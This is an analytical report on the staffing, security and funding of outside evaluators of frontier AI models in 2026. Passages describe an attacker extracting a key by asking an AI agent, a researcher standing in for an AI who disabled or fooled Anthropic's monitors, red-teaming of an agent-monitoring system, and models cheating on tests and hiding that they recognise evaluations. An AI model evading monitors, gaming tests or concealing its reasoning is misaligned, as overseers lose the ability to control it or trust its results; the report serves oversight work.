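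These rules reduce capacity in ways a headcount doesn't show. If a researcher falls ill during an evaluation, whoever is free to take over may not have clearance to see the work. Colleagues without clearance also can't read the transcripts to check for mistakes. Someone who has learned Anthropic's training methods may be an awkward choice for work at OpenAI, even if both companies trust METR. With six people at Anthropic and another assessment planned at OpenAI, METR may have to keep two teams separate within a technical staff of 25.

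The precautions did not prevent two break-in attempts in 2026, one of which partly succeeded. METR (2026) published an account of both in August. In March, an attacker stole METR's access key through the personal cloud server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. The researcher was running AI agents on the server through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

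METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill showed the usage. METR also could not set a spending limit on such a key at the time. Although the key worked only for public models, METR had to revoke the researcher's access, replace the credentials, wipe a laptop, and bring in consultants to confirm that the attacker had taken nothing else.

The second case was more worrying because the attackers seemed to want access to frontier models. In early May they began using AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some output from restricted models had got into it.

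An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had touched the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR had turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Nobody can evaluate an unreleased model during such a shutdown. If it had happened during one of September's ten-day evaluations, METR might have had to cancel or delay its report.

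METR has since hired a security lead, increased its use of consultants, and made plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Two full-time security staff amount to 24 person-months a year of work other than evaluation, which equals the upper limit for Apollo's entire pilot. METR can absorb this with around 40 staff, but the same two posts would be a fifth of a new ten-person organisation. The security workload is therefore a reason to have a few larger evaluators rather than many small ones, although each would hold more companies' secrets and be more attractive to attackers.

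Embedding moves part of this burden to the developer. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, and OpenAI will provide Transluce with devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. Material that stays on the developer's systems can't leak through a mistake in the evaluator's systems. In return, the developer gains more control over the work. Transluce can bring only some of its tools, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening is reasonable, but each rejection reduces the number of people a small evaluator can assign to the work.

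## What a year of audits across the industry would take

About 18 evaluators could probably give six frontier developers a yearly audit and a short test of every major release. METR and Apollo together have roughly 13 to 27 people who could do this work, so they might just manage it if they put off most other projects. Doing the same for twelve developers would take about 31 evaluators. Placing a permanent team of six at each of the twelve would take 72, more than the two organisations' entire staff.

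These figures come from a simple calculation. The year's work consists of company-wide audits, checks of new releases, incident investigations, and the renewal of worn-out tests. Add up the person-months for all of it, divide by the months of useful work one person does in a year, and the result is the number of evaluators, N:

N = [D × (aA + rR + iI) + T] ÷ P

D is the number of developers. Each lowercase letter is the number of times a year each developer needs a particular job, and the matching capital is the number of person-months that job takes. T is added only once because evaluators can use the same tests on every developer's models.

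| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Developers | 6 or 12 | Signatories of the White House Accord, or companies with published frameworks |
| a | Company-wide audits per developer | 1 | Yearly audits in Illinois |
| A | Person-months per audit | 9 | Three earlier jobs added together |
| r | Release checks per developer | 6 | One major release every two months |
| R | Person-months per release check | 1.5 | Middle of the earlier range of one to two |
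| i | Incident investigations per developer | 0.5 | Assumption |
| I | Person-months per investigation | 3 | The Hugging Face investigation, including writing |
| T | Person-months a year spent renewing tests | 48 | Assumption: 24 each at METR and Apollo |
| P | Productive months per person | 9 | Assumption |

A is hard to estimate because neither METR nor Apollo has published a full compliance audit. METR's assessment of four companies took perhaps 4.5 person-months per company, and one of its longer document reviews took about three. An auditor would also have to test safeguards. METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That is about 1.4 person-months, which brings the total to just under nine. The sum may be too high because these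 jobs overlap a little, but it also leaves out biology, most of information security, and the slow work of going through logs.

T is based on METR and Apollo each doing the equivalent of two large updates a year, at about 11 person-months per update, which is what METR's November capability update may have taken. It excludes the contractors who attempt the tasks. P allows for holidays, illness, training, recruitment and the security work that METR expanded after the break-in attempts of 2026.

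### One document review a year

The cheapest useful arrangement is for an outsider to read one report from each developer every year, ask questions, and publish an opinion. If each review takes three person-months and evaluators do nothing else, six developers need 18 person-months of work a year, which requires two evaluators. Twelve developers need three. At the earlier rough figure of $800,000 per METR employee, the staff would cost $1.6 million a year for six developers or $2.4 million for twelve.

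A review like this can expose a bad argument, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey did in May 2026. In the same review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A careful reader can find problems like these without visiting the company. A compliance audit, however, is meant to check whether the company did what its report describes, and a reader can't tell that from outside.

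Two evaluators is also a minimum, because each of METR's recent reviews covered one section of a report, and METR lacks the expertise to review some of the other sections. If each developer needed four specialist reviews, such as reviews of biology, cybersecurity, misalignment and automated research, six developers would need eight evaluators and 12 would need 16.

Companies can also add work by revising a report during the review. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report and a revised version from 3 March, and published a separate document on each.

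### A yearly audit and a check of each release

The second scenario uses every value in the table. Each developer needs 19.5 person-months a year: nine for the yearly audit, nine for six release checks, and 1.5 for incidents. Six developers need 117 person-months, and test renewal adds 48, for a total of 165. At nine person-months per evaluator, that takes 18.3 evaluators. Twelve developers need 282 person-months including test renewal, or 31.3 evaluators.

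Staff to audit six developers would cost about $15 million a year. METR (2025) told donors that it could use about the same amount in 2026 for all three of its workstreams. An organisation of roughly the size METR wanted to be that year could therefore do the audits, but only if it did almost nothing else.

The calculation also spreads the work evenly over the year, but releases don't arrive evenly. The 36 release checks take 54 person-months, which is full-time work for an average of 4.5 people. If all six developers released a model in the same month, the checks would occupy nine people full time. An organisation that hired for the average would have to skip half the checks or do them badly.

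Frequent checks also leave less time for better ones, as Anthropic found with its own testing. Its framework originally required an evaluation every three months. In 2024 Anthropic changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or earlier if a model's effective computing power had quadrupled. Its explanation, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.)

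Anthropic's testers worked for the company that built the models and had full access to them. An outside group with fewer people would presumably feel the same pressure sooner. The easiest way to keep up with 36 releases is to postpone renewing the tests, which then gradually stop finding anything.

The post accepted the six-month interval for the time being but argued that it would become too long as models got closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. Both points are reasonable. Evaluators will have more reason to test every release at the same time as good tests become harder to build.

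### A permanent team in every company

If six evaluators worked inside each developer all year, auditing six developers would take 36 evaluators and auditing twelve would take 72. Renewing tests at the same rate as before would take another five people in either case. By comparison, METR lists 25 technical staff.

| Arrangement | Person-months per developer | Evaluators for six developers | Evaluators for twelve |
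|---|---|---|---|
| One document review a year | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Yearly audit, release checks and incidents | 19.5 | 18 | 31 |
| Permanent team of six | 54 | 36 | 72 |

Staffing the permanent teams would cost about $29 million a year for six developers and $58 million for twelve. Each developer would get nearly three times as much scrutiny as under the yearly audit. A resident team could also handle release checks and incidents itself.

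The figure of six people comes from METR's team at Anthropic, but together they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. At that staffing level, auditing six developers would take 15 full-time evaluators and auditing twelve would take 30, about as many as the yearly audit with release checks would take.

However, METR's confidentiality rules would make it hard for the same six people to split their week between two companies. The part-time evaluators could do general research on their other days, which suits METR, but each developer would still need its own six people.

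### The computing budget

The computing budget depends much more on how deep the investigations go than on how many people carry them out. METR's reported estimate for a rigorous two-month investigation was more than $10 million. One investigation a year at each developer would cost at least $60 million for six developers and $120 million for twelve. Sixty million dollars is about 85% of what donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026.

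Staff would be a minor part of that bill. At METR's rate, three people working for two months cost about $400,000, or 4% of $10 million. Six such investigations would take 36 person-months, or three evaluators' work for a year. METR could find three people more easily than it could find $60 million.

The second scenario needs much less computing because its investigations are short. Three investigations like the one in summer 2026, at $400,000 each, would cost $1.2 million. METR doesn't publish the computing cost of a release check. If each check also cost $400,000, which is probably an overestimate for most of them, 36 checks would cost $14.4 million. The total of $15.6 million would be slightly more than the cost of the staff.

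### Published estimates of audit costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful outside figures. It sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence a reader can have in the result, much as financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
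| 2, moderate | Spends months examining systems and company practices, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Works with the company for several years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Monitors continuously, with methods designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

A real compliance audit would need at least the second level. At the first level, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what its staff do. In their example of a second-level conclusion, the auditor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company "followed" its release procedure for a particular deployment. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced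 developers. When they wrote in January 2026, they considered the two higher levels infeasible or very difficult.

At METR's rough cost per employee, $1 million pays for 15 person-months, two-thirds more than the nine assumed here for a yearly audit. Some of the money would presumably go to computing, lawyers and management, though, so nine may not be far off. Fifteen person-months is also more than three times what METR's four-company assessment probably took per company, which isn't surprising because METR didn't check compliance.

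The estimates differ more for release checks. The $300,000 for a first-level audit would pay for 4.5 person-months of work, three times the 1.5 assumed here. Such an audit would also cover more than METR or Apollo usually can in a few days, including some of the internal decisions behind the system. If every release check were that thorough, auditing six developers would take 30 evaluators instead of 18.

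The two sets of figures agree for permanent teams. Six METR employees cost about $4.8 million a year, which fits the "several million dollars" given for the third level. Brundage and colleagues also mention auditors with employee-like access as one way to provide the continuous monitoring this level requires.

None of this is strong confirmation. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", and the paper's contributors include people from METR and Apollo. The conversion into person-months also depends on a guess about METR's cost per employee. If another auditor paid its staff half as much, the same million dollars would cover 30 person-months.

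The paper's recommended timetable is close to the second scenario. It proposes deep assessments once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and separate reviews after releases and incidents. It also proposes continuous automated monitoring for things that can change within days, such as a filter's settings. The calculation above includes no staff for that monitoring.

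Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public measurements of total audit capacity and its growth. They warn that demanding more audits than the field can provide "encourages corner-cutting". Legislators currently have little information to help them choose a starting date, which may partly explain why California's committee and Illinois chose different ones.

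### Which assumptions matter most

The result depends most on the number of developers and the depth of each release check. The next table starts from six developers and 18 evaluators and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the others at their original values.

| Assumption | Low value | Evaluators | High value | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 14 | 12 | 31 |
| Person-months per release check | 1 | 16 | 4.5 | 30 |
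| Release checks per developer | 3 | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Person-months a year for test renewal | 24 | 16 | 96 | 24 |
| Productive months per person | 11 | 15 | 7 | 24 |
| Person-months per yearly audit | 3 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Incident investigations per developer | 0 | 17 | 2 | 21 |

Raising the yearly audit to 15 person-months would add only four evaluators to the total, because each developer has one yearly audit and six releases a year. If evaluators did only the yearly audits that Illinois requires, at nine person-months each, six developers would need six evaluators and twelve would need twelve.

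The second scenario would take five or six evaluators if every assumption except the number of developers were at its low value, and 78 if those assumptions were all at their high values. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the figure of 18 could easily be wrong by half.

The estimate of 13 to 27 available staff is just as uncertain. The calculation also treats these staff as interchangeable, although neither METR nor Apollo specialises in biology.

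### Access or staff

All of these numbers apply only if companies let the evaluators in. People from Anthropic and METR disagreed in 2024 about whether getting access was the harder part, in a discussion of the same forum post about Anthropic's framework. The post's author had suggested strong outside auditing as a more ambitious way to check decisions that rested mainly with Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no third party that could do such an audit then, and that the idea felt like a "fabricated option".

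A METR employee disagreed. They admitted that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations of all the top companies at short notice, but thought that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck. They wrote that this was especially true of work that needs few people, such as commenting on a draft framework, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

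Each view was convenient for its author's employer. But the events of 2026 mostly support METR's account of 2024, because companies gave evaluators much more access and useful results soon followed. METR's progress report for March to June describes a three-week exercise in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Even a hundred people working outside the company could not have found this out.

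METR also credits the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis for the main result of its four-company assessment, which put limits on the risk without the caveats that METR's earlier projects had needed.

At most developers, access still limits audits more than staffing does. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, five of the twelve companies with published frameworks. Hiring more evaluators wouldn't by itself persuade the other seven to take part. Four people could review a report from each of the twelve every year, so a staff shortage can't explain why outsiders don't do this. These reviews require each company to write a report worth reviewing and agree to answer questions about it.

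Even the most open companies decide what evaluators see and what the public can read. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves. METR's November assessment was an improvement, but it relied on Anthropic's invitation and data. METR also had to leave out much of its evidence, and more staff would not have changed either of these limits.

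OpenAI has presented its agreements with four outside evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can meet the Accord with a few limited projects, and demand for auditors in 2027 could be well below the level in the second scenario.

At companies that have opened up to outside evaluators, however, the evaluators' staffing now seems to be the tighter limit. The gaps in METR's coverage of new releases, the lack of news about its second round of company-wide assessments, and the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI all suggest this, because in each case at least one company had agreed to take part or probably would have.

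The Anthropic employee's doubt from 2024 is also out of date, at least for Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. This is probably both because there are now more capable evaluators and because none of them can do the whole job alone. METR credited "strong interest from candidates" for how well its spring hiring went, so the shortage may be easing a little.

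Outsiders can't tell whether an audit is missing because the company refused access or because the evaluator had no staff available. In the 2024 exchange, the METR employee suggested a sensible remedy for companies with a formal auditing relationship. If METR lacked the capacity for an evaluation, it and the company would announce that the company had done its part and that METR was responsible for the gap. Evaluators could just as usefully announce when they had staff available but the company refused access.

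More access also worsens the staff shortage, because evaluators who can see more have more to examine. If METR put a permanent team of six in each of the four companies in its 2026 assessment, 24 of its 25 listed technical staff would work inside developers, leaving one to build the tests.

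## Paying for more evaluators: donations, company fees and Accenture's entry

By the earlier estimates, the staff and computing for a year of audits and release checks at six frontier developers would cost about $30 million. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $30 million about every four hours. The industry can easily afford auditors, but it's harder for companies to fund evaluators without gaining power over them. METR avoids the problem by relying on donations, Apollo has taken on investors and built a product, and the consulting firm Accenture takes payment from the developer it evaluates.

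### METR's donations

METR's ban on company money also covers donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Barnes described an earlier rule that let employees donate if they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

The current rule excludes some of the most likely donors, since engineers at AI companies understand METR's work and many have become rich. It also rules out fees, so METR has to ask donors for money to hire staff for a new audit, whereas an accounting firm can use the client's fee. METR's growth therefore depends on what donors want to fund rather than on how many developers ask for an audit. If an Illinois developer wanted METR as its yearly auditor in 2028, METR would have to do the work for free, find someone else to pay, or change its rule.

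Donors can't match AI companies' spending. They committed $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, equal to a little over nine hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

METR names many donors but doesn't publish how much each gives, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the $71 million came from a few of them or many. Its early funding was concentrated, since its share of the Audacious Project grant in 2024 was about $17 million, twice what it spent that year.

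Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on its *Support us* page. Two smaller grants bring the foundation's total for 2026 to about $26 million. Epoch AI would probably have to shrink if the foundation stopped funding it. METR could be just as exposed to the loss of a major donor, and it has almost no other income.

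Donors may also tire of funding repeated audits, because the first assessment of a company produces new knowledge, while the fifth may only confirm that little has changed. That confirmation is still useful to the public. METR has begun to make the case for repeated assessments to its supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

Some critics don't consider METR's donors independent. Curi reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which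 is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman suggests that most people would if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid the inspectors.

This is a good argument about public trust, and Bak-Coleman says it concerns the structure rather than anyone's intentions. It doesn't show that a donor has ever changed a finding. Donors' ties to AI companies also vary a lot in strength. A large foundation that holds some Google shares, as most big investors do, has little reason to protect Google from a bad report, but someone whose fortune is mainly in Anthropic shares has a strong reason to protect Anthropic. METR could settle much of the question by publishing the size of each large gift and the donor's main holdings in AI companies.

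### Apollo's investors

Apollo used to depend on donations too. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Such a company can make a profit, but its charter also names a public benefit. Its directors have to balance that benefit, and the interests of people the company affects, against the shareholders' financial interests. This duty is fairly weak in practice, because in Delaware, whose company law many American businesses use, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so the legal form alone is weak evidence of how a company will behave.

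Apollo's main stated reason was that the market for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to serve it at scale. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. Apollo didn't mention recruitment, but the change should also help it hire, because a company can offer its staff shares and a nonprofit like METR can't.

To pay for its product work, Apollo sold shares in a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y. Nine other investors joined, and more wanted to. Apollo didn't publish the amount raised. It said philanthropy would keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research.

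Apollo also added some safeguards:

- **Mission seats.** Apollo reserved one of its three board seats, and will reserve a second when the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- **Payment for intellectual property.** Apollo bought the research and tools it needed from the old nonprofit, at a price based on an outside firm's valuation. Work that donors had paid for therefore didn't pass to investors for nothing.
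- **The nonprofit's remaining money.** Apollo had not settled the nonprofit's future in January, but said the remaining funds would serve its original mission, for example by supporting the field of evaluations.

The mission directors will hold a third of the seats at either board size, so the other directors can outvote them, and Apollo described no veto. They could still object or resign in public, which would embarrass a company whose business is safety. Apollo said it was working on further mechanisms.

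Apollo might pay for evaluations with profits from Watcher, its tool for supervising coding agents. Six more evaluators would cost $4.8 million a year at METR's rough rate of $800,000 each. If Apollo kept 20% of Watcher's sales as profit and spent all of it on evaluators, it would need sales of $24 million a year. A successful software product could reach that, but young software companies usually lose money, and investors tend to want early profits put back into the product.

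For the next few years, Watcher will probably draw more people away from evaluation than its revenue pays for. One sign is Hobbhahn's move from managing the evaluators to the monitoring and product side. Watcher can also help evaluators by providing data on agents in real use. Apollo Research plans to publish risk reports based on large-scale analysis of this data, and records of ordinary work would help its evaluators build more convincing tests.

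The larger worry is that Apollo could sell Watcher to the developers it evaluates. Apollo said it would give priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include those developers. If OpenAI became a customer, Apollo would be evaluating OpenAI's monitoring while also selling it a monitoring tool.

Many people in the field think an evaluator should avoid this position. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. An ordinary fee would meet these conditions, so METR's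 rule is stricter than the letter. Apollo could meet them by not selling Watcher to any developer it evaluates, but it would lose some of the most attractive customers.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced a partnership that doesn't seem to meet the letter's conditions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment, and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

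Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as "committing" the money, but Anthropic wrote "expect", which makes it easier for them to spend less. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, so its investors presumably saw the deal as good business.

Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year. About a week of that funding would equal METR's entire spending for 2024. The number of evaluators the money could support depends on how much each one costs and how much goes to computing, tools, training and other expenses.

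| Yearly cost per evaluator | Evaluators if all the money pays for staff | Evaluators if half does |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $800,000 (rough METR cost) | 500 | 250 |
| $1.2 million (average Anthropic employee) | 333 | 167 |

Even the lowest figure is more than twice the 72 evaluators needed to keep a permanent team of six at each of twelve developers. If the companies spend what they expect to, money will no longer limit outside evaluation at Anthropic. But spending will probably start low and rise, and one developer paying for its own evaluators doesn't directly help the other eleven.

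Accenture also can't hire 167 experienced evaluators, because METR and Apollo have at most a few dozen between them and few other organisations do this work. Hiring those evaluators away might ruin a small nonprofit, so Accenture will mostly have to train people.

Accenture's agreed purchase of Faculty gives it a start in evaluation. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported in January that about 400 Faculty staff would join Accenture, and that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty had worked closely with the British government, including on AI safety. Most of its staff presumably build data and AI systems for customers and have never tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If one in ten could do such testing, Faculty would have about 40 evaluators, well above the estimate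 of 13 to 27 for METR and Apollo together.

Anthropic stressed Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That should help in testing safeguards and in spotting possible product failures at a bank or a hospital. A big consulting firm should also be good at the paperwork in a compliance audit. Knowing how businesses use AI is less relevant to testing whether a model is hiding its intentions, which Apollo has studied for years.

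### Paid by the company, and a large customer too

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, objects that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The partnership was meant to help businesses move from trying AI to using it throughout the company. Accenture therefore earns money when other firms adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture would have a similar conflict of interest in evaluating OpenAI's models. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reported that Accenture had agreed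 a week earlier to train its workers on ChatGPT Enterprise and build it into their work.

Accenture's size makes it less dependent on Anthropic's fees. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, while a ten-person evaluator living on Anthropic's fees would have to close without them. Size doesn't help with the other conflict of interest, because Accenture also helps customers use Claude, and that business could easily become worth more than the evaluation contract.

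Financial auditors have long taken fees from the companies they audit, so payment alone needn't make an audit worthless. But since 2002, American law has barred them from selling most consulting services to those same companies. Congress passed the law after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other work than for the audit. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but had separated from it before the scandal.) No such rule covers AI evaluators. If one did, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Claude.

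Accenture avoids the problem of social ties that Gyges raised about METR, since few of its consultants are likely to move in the same circle as AI company staff. METR says it shares a research centre with some of those staff. METR knows Anthropic's people well but takes no money from the company, whereas Accenture has a large commercial interest there. Anthropic has good reason to use both, provided that each publishes its own conclusions. The signatories of the Forum's letter likewise want several evaluators at each company and want them to say where they disagree.

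According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. That preference fits its earlier position. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a submission to an agency of the US Commerce Department, Anthropic had already asked for more funding for research on evaluations. But with $1 billion to spend, Anthropic could set up a pooled fund itself and invite other developers to join.

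### Pooled funds and levies

In a pooled fund, several developers would pay into one account, and an independent board would choose the evaluators and decide what they examine. A company that disliked a report couldn't stop the funding of the evaluator who wrote it, but it could still leave the fund. If six companies paid equal shares, one departure would remove a sixth of the money. METR already takes money from pools of private donors, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Taking money from a pool of companies would presumably break its present rule, so METR would have to decide whether an independent board was enough reason to change it.

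A levy is harder to escape because the law makes every developer pay. American regulators in other industries are already funded this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers its costs mainly by charging them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. Bak-Coleman sees the commission's resident inspectors as the model for embedded evaluators. A nuclear plant helps pay for its inspectors but can't choose or dismiss them, which protects them better than having a rich and friendly donor would.

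A small levy on AI companies' revenue could pay for the audits. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so a levy of 0.05% on Anthropic alone would raise $34 million. That is enough for the $30 million programme of audits and release checks at all six developers. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the American state laws count as a large frontier developer, would pay $250,000. Its audit might well cost more than that, in which case the largest companies would subsidise the smallest.

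The difficult part is deciding what to tax. Most of Google's and Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and Nvidia's comes mainly from chips, so under a levy on total revenue they would pay far more than Anthropic for about the same amount of auditing. A levy on AI revenue alone would lead to disputes over how much search advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. Legislators could avoid both problems by charging a fixed sum for each yearly audit and another for each major release. Developers would then have a small incentive to release fewer models or to describe more of them as minor updates.

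Illinois law requires each developer to retain its own auditor, as companies do with accountants, rather than using a pool or a levy. The White House Accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. A developer can therefore pick the cheapest or most lenient firm.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors under the Accord, partly to protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and both writers would probably gain from rules that favour established auditors. But they're right about the incentive, because more money for evaluators would do little good if the most careful ones lost the contracts.

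The signatories of the Forum's letter want evaluators to have funding that continues even after an unflattering report. A levy would come closest, since neither a company nor a donor could stop the payments. But a legislature would have to pass it, and the American laws passed so far contain nothing like it. A pooled fund could start much sooner, because it needs only a few companies and a board they don't control.

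### Government institutes

Governments could also employ the evaluators. The strongest example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which in 2025 had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR lists now. It tests models before release, by agreement with the developers, and can draw on secret government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no nonprofit has. A fifth of its technical staff could do the work of the 18 evaluators needed to audit six developers if they spent the whole year on it, but the institute would have to give up a good deal of research.

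The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started much smaller. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. At $300,000 a person, a guess that allows for government pay, that would cover about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Nor would it have covered one two-month investigation of the kind that METR reportedly estimated at more than $10 million. The center may well have more money now, and it can borrow specialists from the rest of NIST.

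Governments could pay nonprofits such as METR for audits instead of hiring civil servants to do them. METR already receives some public money from Britain and the European AI Office, and this arrangement would not break its rule against company money. It would also give governments access to evaluators who won't work for a government salary.

Government evaluators have weaknesses too. A new administration can change an institute's priorities or cut its budget, and a government that wants its national companies to win may not welcome a report that slows them down. The British institute also relies on companies' cooperation for access, as METR does. Public funding works best alongside other sources, because an evaluator shielded from developers' financial pressure is still exposed to the government's.

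### Whom the companies have hired so far

The Accord's six signatories have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. By early December, none appeared to have named one specifically for that purpose.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the furthest along because they already had evaluators. Anthropic could probably name METR, SecureBio or Accenture as its auditor, and OpenAI already counts its agreements with four outside groups towards the Accord. METR assessed Google and Meta in the spring, so they at least have an evaluator that knows them. Nvidia and SpaceX would be starting without an evaluator, with less than a month left. They would most likely choose a commercial audit firm, since it can sign a contract quickly and find the staff later.

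## Covering more with the same staff: automation, shared tools and fewer full audits

METR and Apollo could also cover more developers without hiring anyone. AI models can do much of the reading, shared software and checklists shorten the preparation, and evaluators can skip releases that change little. With six developers, checking a release only after a large jump in capability would cut the earlier estimate of 18 evaluators to about 14. These measures save little time on interviews, arguments over redactions, or deciding whether a company's evidence is good enough.

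### AI models as transcript readers

METR's standard software test produces about 1,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need 167 hours to read them, or about one person-month. That is two-thirds of the time assumed earlier for an entire release check. Evaluators therefore have another AI model check the transcripts for specific problems, such as whether the agent cheated, and then read the ones it flags. If it flags 50, reading them takes about eight hours.

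An early example of automated review is METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out during the tests. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR expected that extending the method to stronger models would take considerable work.

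The result of the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the cheating. Faster automated review would have found the same cheating sooner, but people would still have had to decide what the score meant. METR also thinks a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so someone has to judge whether the instructions were clear.

Skipping human review can badly distort a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon first appeared to be roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and METR stopped counting those that relied on cheating. METR had seen a similar problem with automatic scoring in 2025, when an agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review.

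Reading transcripts will also become less useful if models stop writing down the important parts of their reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have recognised fewer tests or written less about the ones it recognised, and an AI reader that sees only the transcripts can't easily tell which.

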